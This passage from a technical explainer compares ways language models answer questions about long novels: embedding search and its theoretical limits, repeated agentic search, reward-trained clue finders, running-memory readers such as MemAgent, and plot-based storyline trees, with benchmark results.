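2. An embedding model turns each passage into one vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers.
3. The same model turns the question into a vector, and the search tool keeps the three passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.
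4. A language model answers from those three passages, which are about 1% of the novel.

For the question "Who took the case?", this search probably finds clue C, because that passage contains the words "took the case". The other two results are probably passages that mention the case, which are common in a detective novel about a stolen case. Clues A and B share no wording with the question. Each clue also fills only a fifth of its passage, so the passage's vector mostly represents other events. The model would answer "the lodger from room 7", which is true but doesn't identify the lodger.

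Returning more passages helps only if the missing clues rank fairly high. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, a vector search had to return more than 15% of the lines to be sure of including evidence worded differently from the question. The same share of the novel would be about 45 passages, or 23,000 tokens, and clues A and B may rank even lower.

### How many combinations one vector can handle

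Some questions need several passages, and a vector search can return a particular set of passages only if some question vector ranks all of them above the rest of the collection. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, once the collection is large enough, vectors of a fixed size can't make every possible set retrievable.

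Suppose that all vectors have length one and d entries, and that the k right passages must score at least 2γ higher than every other passage. For any two different sets of k passages, some passage i belongs only to the first set and some passage j only to the second. The first set's question vector must give i a score at least 2γ higher than j, and the second set's must do the reverse. The two question vectors must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

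Now draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. If M is the number of ways to choose k passages from n, then

M ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln M / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a search that can return any set of 100 passages from a million needs vectors of at least 425 numbers. To return any set of 1,000, it needs vectors of at least 3,296. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers, and web-scale search tools mostly use fewer than 1,000.

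The size of the vector is probably not what keeps a search from finding clues A and B, because a single novel has too few passages for this limit to matter. For the novel's 293 passages, the formula requires only 7 numbers to return any three passages and 78 to return any hundred. The true requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a program adjust all the vectors freely, returning every pair from 100 passages took more than 18 numbers, while the formula gives 4. But by the curve they fitted to these experiments, returning every pair from 293 passages would still take only about 32 numbers.

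Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, the benchmark on which the repaired BlockSearch beat a vector search. It has 50,000 short documents that list what people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with exactly two right documents. All the right documents come from a group of 46, and the questions cover almost all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that group.

On the full collection, the vector models struggled to get 20% of the right documents into their top 100, while an ordinary word search came close to a perfect score. With only the 46 documents to search, the best vector model still had fewer than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one input and answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the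 word search's score on the small collection fell by 89%, while that of a Qwen3 vector model fell by 39%.

The bound doesn't explain these scores, because 12 numbers per vector are enough to separate all the pairs in a group of 46, and the models used at least 1,024. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept each document's vector fixed and calculated the best possible vector for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents, while the vectors that trained models produced for the same questions rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. The right documents could be retrieved from the index, but the models couldn't produce the question vectors needed to do it.

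Storing several vectors per passage helps. A multi-vector model keeps one vector for every token and scores a passage by adding up its best match for each token of the question. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, a multi-vector model found 99.8% of the right documents for new questions, while a Qwen3 model with one vector per document found 6.8%. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, also proved that for some collections a single vector would have to be exponentially large, while several vectors of moderate total size are enough. For a novel, matching single tokens should make "room 7" easier to find inside a long passage, but it can't connect the original question to clue A.

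### Searching again after reading

In repeated search, often called agentic retrieval, the model reads the first results, writes down what is still missing, and turns that into a new query. It continues until it decides to answer. On the lodger question, the process could look like this:

| Query | Clue found | Note | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took the case? | C | The lodger from room 7 took it | The lodger's name |
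| Name of the lodger in room 7 | A | The lodger signs as Vale | Who Vale is |
| Who uses the name Vale? | B | Captain Orr's brother uses it | Nothing |

Each query uses words from the passage retrieved before it, so the second query shares "lodger" and "room 7" with clue A. With three passages per search, the model reads about 4,600 tokens in total, and writing notes gives it the same extra depth as written reasoning.

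*ComoRAG* (2025) describes a more elaborate version for long stories. The system searches once and tries to answer. If the model signals that it can't, it writes new queries based on the original question, all earlier queries and the notes from the last round. The system runs each query against three indexes: the raw passages, summaries of passages on similar topics, and summaries of consecutive passages that follow the plot. The model notes what each result adds, combines this with its older notes, and tries again to answer.

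The paper's example is "Why did Snape kill Dumbledore?", a question about the Harry Potter books. A search on the two names finds the killing. Further searches find that Snape both bullies and protects Harry, and this contradiction prompts the model to keep searching until it finds that the killing was an act of loyalty.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the loop raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about classic novels from 64.6% to 72.9%, and most of the gain came in the first two or three rounds. Simpler repetition also helped. On questions about detective novels, RAPTOR, which indexes summaries, scored 58.0% with one search and 64.8% with repeated searches, while ComoRAG scored 68.2%. When models had to write answers in their own words, ComoRAG had almost no lead over the other repeated search on NarrativeQA, where both scored 31.4 on a word-overlap measure.

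### Clues without a searchable name

The lodger question suits repeated search because every clue contains a name or number that leads to the next. Other evidence has no such link. The answer to "When does Orr begin to suspect his brother?" may be a scene in which Orr quietly locks a drawer after dinner. A model that reads the scene can recognise the suspicion, but nothing in the question would lead it to search for a drawer.

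*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) measured this difference between recognising evidence and finding it. In one task, the system has to find an exchange from a US congressional hearing among 213,650 passages, using a description of features such as its tone and the speakers' tactics, without names, dates or distinctive wording. A strong vector search put the right passage in its top ten for 7.9% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could search four times and read 25 passages each time, did so for 18.5%. But when GPT-5.2 only had to rank a few hundred candidates that always included the right passage, it put that passage in its top ten 95.7% of the time.

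Repeated search can even make results worse. In another task, the system had to find texts by the same author as a given extract, but on different subjects. The vector search returned 13.2% of the right texts in its top ten, while the repeated search returned 3.4%. Turning an extract into search terms probably keeps its subject but loses its style.

One possible remedy is to have a model describe every passage before any question arrives. On a task about mathematical problems that share a method of proof, such descriptions raised a ranking score from 0.098 to 0.138. Describing the exact property the questions asked about raised it to 0.276, but in practice nobody knows that property in advance. *ImpliRet* (2025) also found that search fails when documents only imply the needed fact, for example through arithmetic or a relative date.

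### When an early guess steers the search

Each query depends on what the model has already read, so a misleading first result can affect all the later searches. Suppose the first search for the stolen case returns a scene in which a porter carries a case to the station. The model may then search for the porter, find several more passages about him, and never find anything about room 7.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models and 1,000 small invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents each. In one experiment, the first page of results always contained a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Placing the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the models received all the evidence in full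 at the start, Xiao and Yu found no effect of order for nine of the ten. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the searching models had only three actions and saw nine-word previews until they opened a document.

In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42.0 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 43.5, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy. The two OpenAI models' searches also returned opposing evidence much less often, so the suggested answer seems to have shaped their queries. Claude Haiku 4.5 found opposing evidence as often as before but still lost 15.2 points, so finding the evidence isn't always enough. Instructions that made models open more opposing documents sometimes lowered their accuracy.

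Xiao and Yu also started nine models off with ten steps of fruitless searching. Compared with ten neutral steps, this made Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely to move to a productive line of search, and the other eight models 0 to 17.4 points less likely. Real search logs contain similar behavior. According to *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which covers more than 14 million search requests, about a third of query changes in fact-finding sessions were near-repeats. In one session, the third through eighth queries differed only in minor wording.

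Listing what is unknown before forming a theory may help. In *Self-Awareness before Action*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each missing premise into a question and resolve it before naming a culprit. This improved results on 31 detective puzzles. But the puzzles averaged only about 1,000 words, so the model could read each one in full and never had to search for clues.

### When to stop

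After two searches in the lodger example, the model has found that the thief signs as Vale. That looks like a complete answer, and nothing in clue A or C suggests that Vale is a false name, so the model may stop searching. A model can also stop because it found nothing. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that searched for mutations of a gene linked to a brain condition, found no direct match on the first page, and concluded that no evidence existed. It didn't try a synonym or a broader query.

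Du and colleagues worked out what hasty answers cost. Suppose that after each search a model gives a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability e, and otherwise searches again. If these probabilities never change and the number of searches is unlimited, its final accuracy is

a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a / (a + e)

With a = 0.2, a cautious model with e = 0.05 is eventually right 80% of the time, and a hasty one with e = 0.2 only 50%. In one-shot retrieval both would score 20%, because answering "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. The formula overestimates the accuracy of real systems, since a search that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, but the SagaScale results show the same pattern. In one-shot retrieval, 39.7% of the answers that GPT-4.1 mini attempted were wrong, against 12.3% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Repeated search raised GPT-4.1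 mini's score by only 1.3 points and Opus 4's by 17.2.

Even with careful searching, a model can't reliably determine whether it has read enough. Counting Captain Orr's lies, for example, requires finding every relevant scene, but a search that returns three passages at a time doesn't show how many remain.

### Search against reading the whole novel

SagaScale compares one search, repeated search and full reading on the same questions. It contains 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. Du and colleagues gave a model part of each novel's encyclopedia page and matching passages from the book, and had it write questions that need several pieces of information. They removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book, which eliminated most of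 the original 11,584. In a check of 100 remaining questions, 95 were completely correct.

In repeated search, a model could make up to eight queries and got three passages for each. The table gives percent accuracy on the novels that fit in each model's context window. The Claude and o1 scores cover only shorter novels, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Window (tokens) | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
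|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1 million | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 200,000 | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| o1 | 200,000 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 |
| Average of all 14 configurations | | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 |

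With one search, the choice of model made little difference. Every model scored between 43.5% and 52.3% on the full set of questions, and on two thirds of the questions the models were either all right or all wrong. The quality of the three passages evidently decided the result. With repeated search, scores ranged from 40.3% to 64.8%, and 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved with one search were solved by at least one model. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.3%.

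The strongest models did best when they read the full text, and o1's low score there is partly due to formatting failures. After reading a whole novel, o1 failed to put its answer in the required format 31.1% of the time. If all of those answers were counted as wrong, o1 was right on about 75% of the rest, which is higher than its score with repeated search.

Longer books lowered accuracy under all three methods. Du and colleagues found that scores were lower on all books up to a million tokens than on books of up to 128,000 tokens, by 6.8 points for one search, 5.5 for repeated search and 6.3 for full reading. These figures understate the effect because the larger group includes the short books. If the short books were compared only with longer ones, the drops would be about 8.0, 6.4 and 7.4 points. Under full reading, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all declined with length,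 but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was stable at every length. Memory of the books is unlikely to explain this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 10.4% of the questions without them.

The comparison probably understates how well search can do. Eight searches return at most 24 passages, about 5% of an average English novel in the set, and the embedding model dates from 2023. All the language models are also at least a year old. Still, the 19-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is large, and a better search method would have to close it without retrieving much more of the book. Search remains the cheaper choice, and it is the only one of the three that works when the book doesn't fit in the model's context window.

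### Why search is hard to learn from answers

A search tool that learned from its mistakes might close some of this gap. Attention learns from answers alone which text is relevant, because a small change in a score slightly changes the softmax weights and therefore the answer. Training can calculate that effect and adjust the scores. A search tool that keeps the top three passages makes a discrete choice. Raising a passage's score from 0.61 to 0.62 changes nothing unless it moves the passage into the top three, where it replaces another, so training gets no information from small changes.

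Reinforcement learning avoids this by trial and error. The system picks a set of passages S with probability p(S), answers, and receives a reward R, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model's numbers in proportion to

R × ∇ log p(S)

where ∇ log p(S) is the direction of change that makes choosing S more likely. The method needs no information about how the answer would change if a score changed slightly, but it treats all the passages in S alike.

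A single reward is weak evidence of which passages mattered. There are about 4.1 million ways to pick three of the novel's 293 passages. Suppose an untrained search finds the right three 1% of the time, and the model answers a four-choice question correctly 90% of the time with them and 25% of the time without them. Then 0.9% of all attempts produce a right answer from the right passages and 24.75% produce one by a lucky guess, so fewer than 4% of the rewards go to the right passages. The lucky guesses are spread over many different sets of passages, so their effect averages out, but only over many questions. In repeated search, a good first query can also go unrewarded because the model stopped one step too soon.

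Labels for the right passages would remove much of this noise but may not be enough. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, Wikum and colleagues trained two vector models on questions with known right documents. The models found more than 95% of the right documents for the training questions but only 15% and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a search task that a small network could perform perfectly but that is practically impossible to learn. Changing one word of a question can change the right documents completely, so a model learns almost nothing about one question from others that look like it. Any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to beat chance, and under certain conditions this includes standard training. The task is artificial, so searching real novels may be much easier.

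### Made-up labels in 2021

Researchers first tried to get around the lack of labels by guessing them. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, trained a search model for the full-story task of NarrativeQA, which gives questions and answers but no evidence. They tried three sources of labels:

- **Answer-assisted search.** A word search runs once with the question and once with the question plus its correct answer. Passages that appear in both sets of results count as evidence.
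- **Sentences as questions.** The researchers took a sentence out of a passage, treated it as a question, and trained the model to find the passage it came from.
- **The reader's choice.** The answering model picks the passages that make it most likely to give the correct answer, and the search model learns to rank those highly.

Answer-assisted labels helped most. Combined with the sentence exercise, they raised the share of questions whose exact answer appeared in the top five passages from 19.0% to 24.8%. The highest possible share was 30.8%, because the search model only reordered 32 passages from a word search. Adding the reader's choices to the answer-assisted labels worsened the results, perhaps because the answering model used its own wording and didn't reliably choose the right passages.

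| System | Answer score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| No book text | 16.8 |
| Word search | 24.5 |
| Trained search | 27.0 |
| Trained search and improved reader | 29.2 |
| Word search that also knows the correct answer, with the improved reader | 39.3 |

Training the search added 2.5 points, while giving the search the correct answer would have added another 10 to the best system's score. About 75% of the questions were about events, and the trained search was especially weak on questions about their causes. For these, the overlap between the retrieved passages and the correct answer scored 38, compared with 64 for questions about how two people or things are related. A story often states a relationship in one phrase but leaves the reader to work out a cause.

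### Rewards for the evidence itself

*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning but rewarded the choice of passages directly. It uses two trained copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. A program uses search scores to decide where to cut the story into segments. The first copy, the Finder, reads one segment at a time, decides whether it contains a clue, and gives a short reason that cites paragraph numbers. The program then puts the selected segments in story order, up to a fixed length. The second copy, the Interpreter, answers from these segments and also cites paragraphs. It rechecks its answers for true-or-false claims and for question types that often cause mistakes.

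The Finder's training data mark which paragraphs contain the evidence. When a segment contains a clue, the Finder earns 1.5 points for keeping it and up to 1.5 more for citing the right paragraphs. It earns 1.25 points for correctly rejecting a segment without a clue. If it misses a clue, it gets only a small credit for writing its output in the right format. Training compares the rewards of several outputs for the same input, and the Finder learns which ones scored above the group's average.

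This removes most of the difficulty of assigning credit, because every segment gets its own reward. But a model can't learn to search this way from answers alone, since someone has to mark the evidence first.

Zhu and colleagues tested ClueWeaver on 310 questions from four benchmarks, mostly about novels, and it answered 59.0% correctly. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% when it read the text directly, but its input was limited to about 30,000 tokens, which left out most of a long novel. The best repeated-search method using that model scored 52.6%, and RAG-DDR, an earlier method that also trains its parts with rewards, scored 51.6%. With inputs of up to 127,000 tokens, GPT-5 nano scored 61.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.9%.

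Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it again on detective novels. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 104 questions, so the table also gives the implied number of correct answers.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Right answers out of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 55.8 | 58 |
| Interpreter without reward training | 54.8 | 57 |
| No second check of the answer | 51.0 | 53 |
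| No Finder: all retrieved passages go to the Interpreter | 50.0 | 52 |
| Neither copy has reward training | 50.0 | 52 |
| Finder without reward training | 49.0 | 51 |

Selecting clues added 5.8 points, but only after the Finder was trained. Using an untrained Finder was slightly worse than using none, presumably because it threw away evidence that the Interpreter needed. The differences amount to six or seven questions, so they could easily shrink in a larger test. No version removes only the paragraph citations, so it's unclear whether citing clues improves accuracy or mainly lets a person check the answer. ClueWeaver's remaining failures were mostly on questions whose clues were far apart and depended on one another, or had little wording in common with the question.

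## Reading in order with a running memory

A search can miss any passage that its queries don't match. A model that reads the whole book in order sees every passage, and the book doesn't have to fit in its context window if the model keeps a running memory, a set of notes that it rewrites as it reads. But the model has to choose what to write down before it knows what later chapters will make important.

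### The algorithm and its cost

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, use this procedure:

1. Cut the text into pieces of 5,000 tokens, which gives 30 pieces for the 150,000-token novel.
2. Give the model the question, its current notes (empty at first) and the next piece.
3. Have the model write new notes of at most 1,024 tokens, which replace the old ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text ends.
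5. Give the model only the question and the final notes, and have it answer.

If q is the question, c_t is piece number t and m_t is the notes after that piece, then

m_t = f(q, m_(t−1), c_t)

and the answer depends only on q and the last notes.

Every step fits in a window of 8,192 tokens, so the computation per step doesn't depend on the book's length, and the total grows linearly with it. Reading the novel in thirty steps takes at most 30 × 8,192², or about 2 billion, comparisons between pairs of tokens per attention head, while reading it in one pass takes 22.5 billion.

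The method can still be slow, because the model writes up to 31,000 tokens of notes for the novel and must finish the notes on each piece before starting the next. *MemDuet* (2026) reduces the waiting by checking many pieces in parallel against the current notes. It skips those that add nothing, updates the notes from the first useful piece, and then checks the later pieces again with the new notes.

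### Learning what to write down

Without special training, models take poor notes, and their accuracy falls substantially as the text grows. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The model reads the same text 16 times with some randomness, producing different notes and answers. Each attempt scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each attempt's score and applies the result to every step of that attempt. If four of the 16 answers are right, each step in those four attempts gets +0.75, which makes similar notes more likely, and each step in the other twelve gets −0.25.

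As in learned search, the signal is noisy, since a model can take perfect notes on piece 3 and still get −0.25 for a mistake on piece 29. But the training is end-to-end and needs no evidence labels.

The training texts were at most 60,000 tokens long. The main test used questions from HotpotQA. Answering each one requires two Wikipedia paragraphs, which were hidden among up to 6,400 articles. The table gives percent accuracy on 128 questions at each length. All three systems build on Qwen2.5-14B.

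| System | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 448,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| One pass over the whole text | 60.2 | 50.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | too long |
| One search for eight articles | 78.1 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 64.8 |

MemAgent lost less than ten points while the text grew 500-fold. The one-pass model is weak by current standards, so the search is the more useful comparison. At 896,000 tokens, the search was only 1.6 points behind MemAgent, or about two questions. These questions evidently contain enough of the right names for a search to find the evidence, and the same names also help a model decide what to note.

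MemAgent rewrites its notes after every piece, including the many that contain nothing useful, and the notes soon fill up. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, added two yes-or-no decisions to each step, an idea they took from gated recurrent networks. The model decides whether the piece contains anything worth noting, and if not, it leaves the old notes unchanged. It also decides whether it has enough evidence to stop reading. Training rewards each correct decision about updating and penalizes stopping at the wrong place, more heavily if the model stops too early. This requires labels that show which pieces contain evidence, so the system, unlike MemAgent, is not trained end to end.

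Averaged over lengths from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, the gated version of Qwen2.5-7B and MemAgent both scored about 76% on HotpotQA. On a needle test that asks for every number attached to a word, the gated version scored 95.2%, compared with 81.7% for MemAgent. Its larger benefit was speed. When all the evidence lay in the first fifth of an 896,000-token text, the running time fell from 1,692 seconds to 455, while accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.1%. Stopping early does not help with counting questions, such as how often Captain Orr lies.

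Alibaba's *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) has the model write notes and a short plan for reading the next piece. Alibaba first trained the model to read texts of up to 120,000 tokens in one pass, then trained a copy to take notes, and merged the two models. The table shows its scores on two harder tests, the MRCR lookup test and CorpusQA, whose questions need evidence scattered through a large collection.

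| System | MRCR, 128,000–512,000 tokens | MRCR, 512,000–1 million | CorpusQA, 1 million | CorpusQA, 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole text | 53.8 | 39.5 | 53.1 | too long |
| QwenLong-L1.5, notes | 34.9 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, notes, without this training | 16.6 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 9.5 |
| MemAgent 14B | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 9.1 |

The training helped, but a model that could see the whole text did much better. MemAgent's steady scores on HotpotQA therefore depended on questions that need only two paragraphs each. The notes have far less room for evidence spread over hundreds of passages.

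### Clues that don't look important yet

This method can fail even on a question with a few short clues if the clues come in the wrong order. In the lodger novel, clue A is in piece 3, clue B in piece 15 and clue C in piece 29. Room 7 becomes important only at clue C, long after the model has discarded piece 3.

Yu and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind. MemAgent had to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*. At step 143, it read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but left this out of its notes as irrelevant. At step 215, it read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but its notes didn't mention Bill Murray. They instead contained a racing driver and his younger brother.

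A model could try to avoid this by noting every detail that might matter, but notes of limited length can't always hold them all. Suppose the first half of a book settles 20,000 independent yes-or-no details, and the second half may depend on any one of them. That is about one detail for every four tokens of the half-novel, so the book would have to be very dense or somewhat longer than ours. There are 2^20,000 possible first halves. Notes of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take only 100,000^1,024 forms, or about 2^17,000, since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6. There are more first halves than possible notes, so at least two first halves must lead to the same notes. If the second half depends on a detail on which they differ, the model gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

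Computer scientists study this as the INDEX problem. Alice has a string of M bits, Bob has a position in the string, and Alice sends Bob one message from which he must work out the bit at that position. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) explains that the message must grow in proportion to M even if Bob may be wrong a fixed share of the time, a result it credits to work from the 1990s. For a book, the message is the notes Alice takes on the first half, and Bob reads the rest with only those notes. Many of the best-known limits on programs that read data once with little memory come from such one-way problems, according to Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015).

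Allowing errors shows how strict the limit is. If the model may be wrong about a share ε of the details, the notes need at least

M × (1 − H(ε)) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With 17,000 bits of memory and 20,000 details, the model must be wrong about at least 2% of them. With 100,000 details, the minimum error rate is 26%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Real details are related to one another, which makes them easier to compress.

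However, models write their notes in ordinary sentences, which use the space far less efficiently than the theory allows. At ten tokens per fact, 1,024 tokens hold about 100 facts, while the novel has about 1,600 passages. Longer notes aren't an easy fix. When Yu and colleagues gave the 14B model 4,096 tokens of notes and shorter pieces of text, its average on five question-answering tests fell from 51.0 to 48.5.

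### Facts that the model notes and then loses

A model can also write down the right fact and lose it later. In another of MemAgent's failures, the notes were already full of irrelevant companies when the model read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. The model added this fact at the end of the notes, where the length limit cut it off. When it later rewrote the notes, it listed a different company's headquarters for Tata Consultancy Services.

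In *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, Li, Yeh and Li (2026) measured how often the right answer entered the notes at any point, and how often it was still there at the end. It entered the notes about equally often at every text length, but at 896,000 tokens it was still there at the end in fewer than 30% of those cases. Accuracy fell from 62.2% at 7,000 tokens to 21.6% at 896,000. Li and colleagues ran MemAgent's procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, seemingly without the reinforcement learning, since the trained MemAgent scored 75.8% on a test of the same kind.

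To fix this, they split the notes into four blocks of 1,024 tokens and rewrite only the block that has gone longest without a change, so each fact goes through a quarter as many rewritings. If a fact survives every rewriting with the same probability, a survival rate of 30% should rise to 0.30^(1/4), or 74%. Li and colleagues measured 73.96%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores that facts from late passages go through fewer rewritings than facts from early ones, but it supports their explanation. Accuracy rose to 49.7%.

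The four blocks don't help with clue A, because they can only protect what the model wrote down. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) searches through old notes. This can recover a fact that the model noted and then overwrote, but it also can't help with one the model never noted.

### When a bounded memory is enough

The INDEX argument applies only when the reader learns what it needs after the relevant text has passed, so it doesn't cover a reader who starts with a question that names what to keep. A model asked where Captain Orr was born can ignore everything else and needs only a few tokens of notes. Yu and colleagues found that MemAgent did equally well when they put half of the evidence at the very beginning of the text and half at the very end, as one would expect if the question shows what to keep.

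Repetition also helps. If the landlady mentions in the last chapter that the lodger in room 7 called himself Vale, a model that missed clue A gets another chance to record it, when its memory already marks the room as important. Mystery writers often repeat clues near the end, but a test question may concern a detail that the author never repeats.

The third solution is to let the model reread the text. In *MemReread*, Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) have the model check its final notes for gaps, write a more specific question, and read the whole text again with that question. In the lodger novel, the model finds clue C on the first reading. It can then ask who the lodger in room 7 really is, and on the second reading note "Vale" in piece 3 and recognize the name in piece 15. Two readings are enough for these three clues because clue B comes after clue A. If the clues ran backwards through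 the book, the model could need a new reading for each one.

Ji and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, which could reread up to three times, on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Averaged over eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, it scored 58.4%, against 44.6% for MemAgent with a model of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is hundreds of times larger and read the text in one pass, averaged 56.8%. It scored slightly higher than the rereading model at 8,000 tokens (72.7% against 70.3%), but much lower at a million (25.8% against 45.3%). Each rereading takes as much computation as the first reading, so the total still grows linearly with length but can be up to four times that of a single reading. Training therefore favors right answers that needed fewer rereadings. A faster version, which rereads only the pieces selected by a word search, averaged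 53.1%.

### Networks that carry a fixed-size state

The same limit applies inside some neural networks. A recurrent network passes a state of fixed size from token to token, and so does a state-space model such as Mamba, a newer design that is faster to train. Linear attention ends up in the same position. It replaces the exponential in softmax with a product of two parts, φ(k) from the key and φ(q) from the query. For the weighted sum of the values v, this means

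Σ v (φ(k) · φ(q)) = (Σ v φ(k)ᵀ) φ(q)

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve the query, so the model can keep it as one table, update it after every token, and throw away the individual keys and values. This saves a great deal of memory, but the table has a fixed size however long the book is.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved a lower bound on the size of this memory. Suppose a network reads N tokens and then a position, and must return the token at that position. If its state has m numbers of p bits each, then m × p must be at least N. In the proof, Alice runs the network on the text and sends its state to Bob, who must use it to find the token at a position Alice doesn't know. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) applies the same argument to recurrent networks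 on several other kinds of lookup. One layer of softmax attention can do the first lookup with vectors whose length grows only with log N. It avoids the limit because it stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the text, as described earlier.

The bound is loose for large networks. A state of 8,192 numbers in each of 80 layers, at 16 bits per number, holds 10.5 million bits. Writing down the whole novel takes 150,000 × 16.6 bits, or 2.5 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a network remembering every word, and it guarantees failure only for texts more than about four times as long.

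A network may not learn to use its state this well. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) studied whether small layers, whose size hardly grows with the text, can look up the bit at a given position. They proved that if the position comes after the text, no fixed number of such layers can do this in a recurrent network, in Mamba or in linear attention restricted to earlier tokens, even with unlimited precision. In their experiments, all three failed to learn the task with up to four layers and only 64 bits to remember. When the position came first, one small recurrent layer was enough, since it could carry the position forward and store the right bit when it got there. So a network with a fixed-size state should get the question before the book.

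### Organizing a story by its plot

A running memory is built for one question, so the model has to reread the book for the next. Its notes also tend to be an unsorted list. Giving each character a separate block of notes leaves little room, since 1,024 tokens split among 20 characters is only about 38 words each. A better plan is to build a larger outline once, independent of any question, and keep the full text available for looking up details.

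*Storyline Trees* does this for novels. A language model divides each chapter into scenes wherever the time, place or focus changes. For each scene, it writes a title, a synopsis and a sentence or so on the scene's importance to the story. It then reads the descriptions in order and writes a few top-level storylines. Next, it uses the scene descriptions to divide those storylines into more specific ones. The finished tree has four levels. The paper also builds trees from the bottom up, by grouping similar scenes and summarizing each group, but these did slightly worse in every test.

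To answer a question, the system first searches the original text of the scenes and returns the 20 best matches. The model reads these scenes and the whole tree, then either answers or picks a storyline, whose title becomes the next search query. This repeats for up to ten rounds. The table shows percent accuracy on three sets of questions about novels. Every system uses Qwen3-30B except QwenLong-L1.5, a retrained model of the same size. The models had to answer in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

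| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole novel, cut to fit if necessary | 30.9 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| MemAgent's notes | 27.4 | 40.1 | 52.7 |
| QwenLong-L1.5 | 32.2 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Repeated search without a tree | 33.4 | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Storyline tree | 35.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |

The tree beat MemAgent's notes by 7 to 11 points on each test. Much of this lead comes from searching the scenes repeatedly, since the same search without a tree scored only 1.0 point lower on NovelQA and 2.5 points lower on DetectiveQA. The tree made a larger difference on LiteraryQA, where it added 6.2 points. Scenes also worked better as units than chapters, which scored 30.4% on DetectiveQA. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, the notes beat reading the whole novel on NovelQA, 56.3% to 51.8%, but the tree reached 60.3%.

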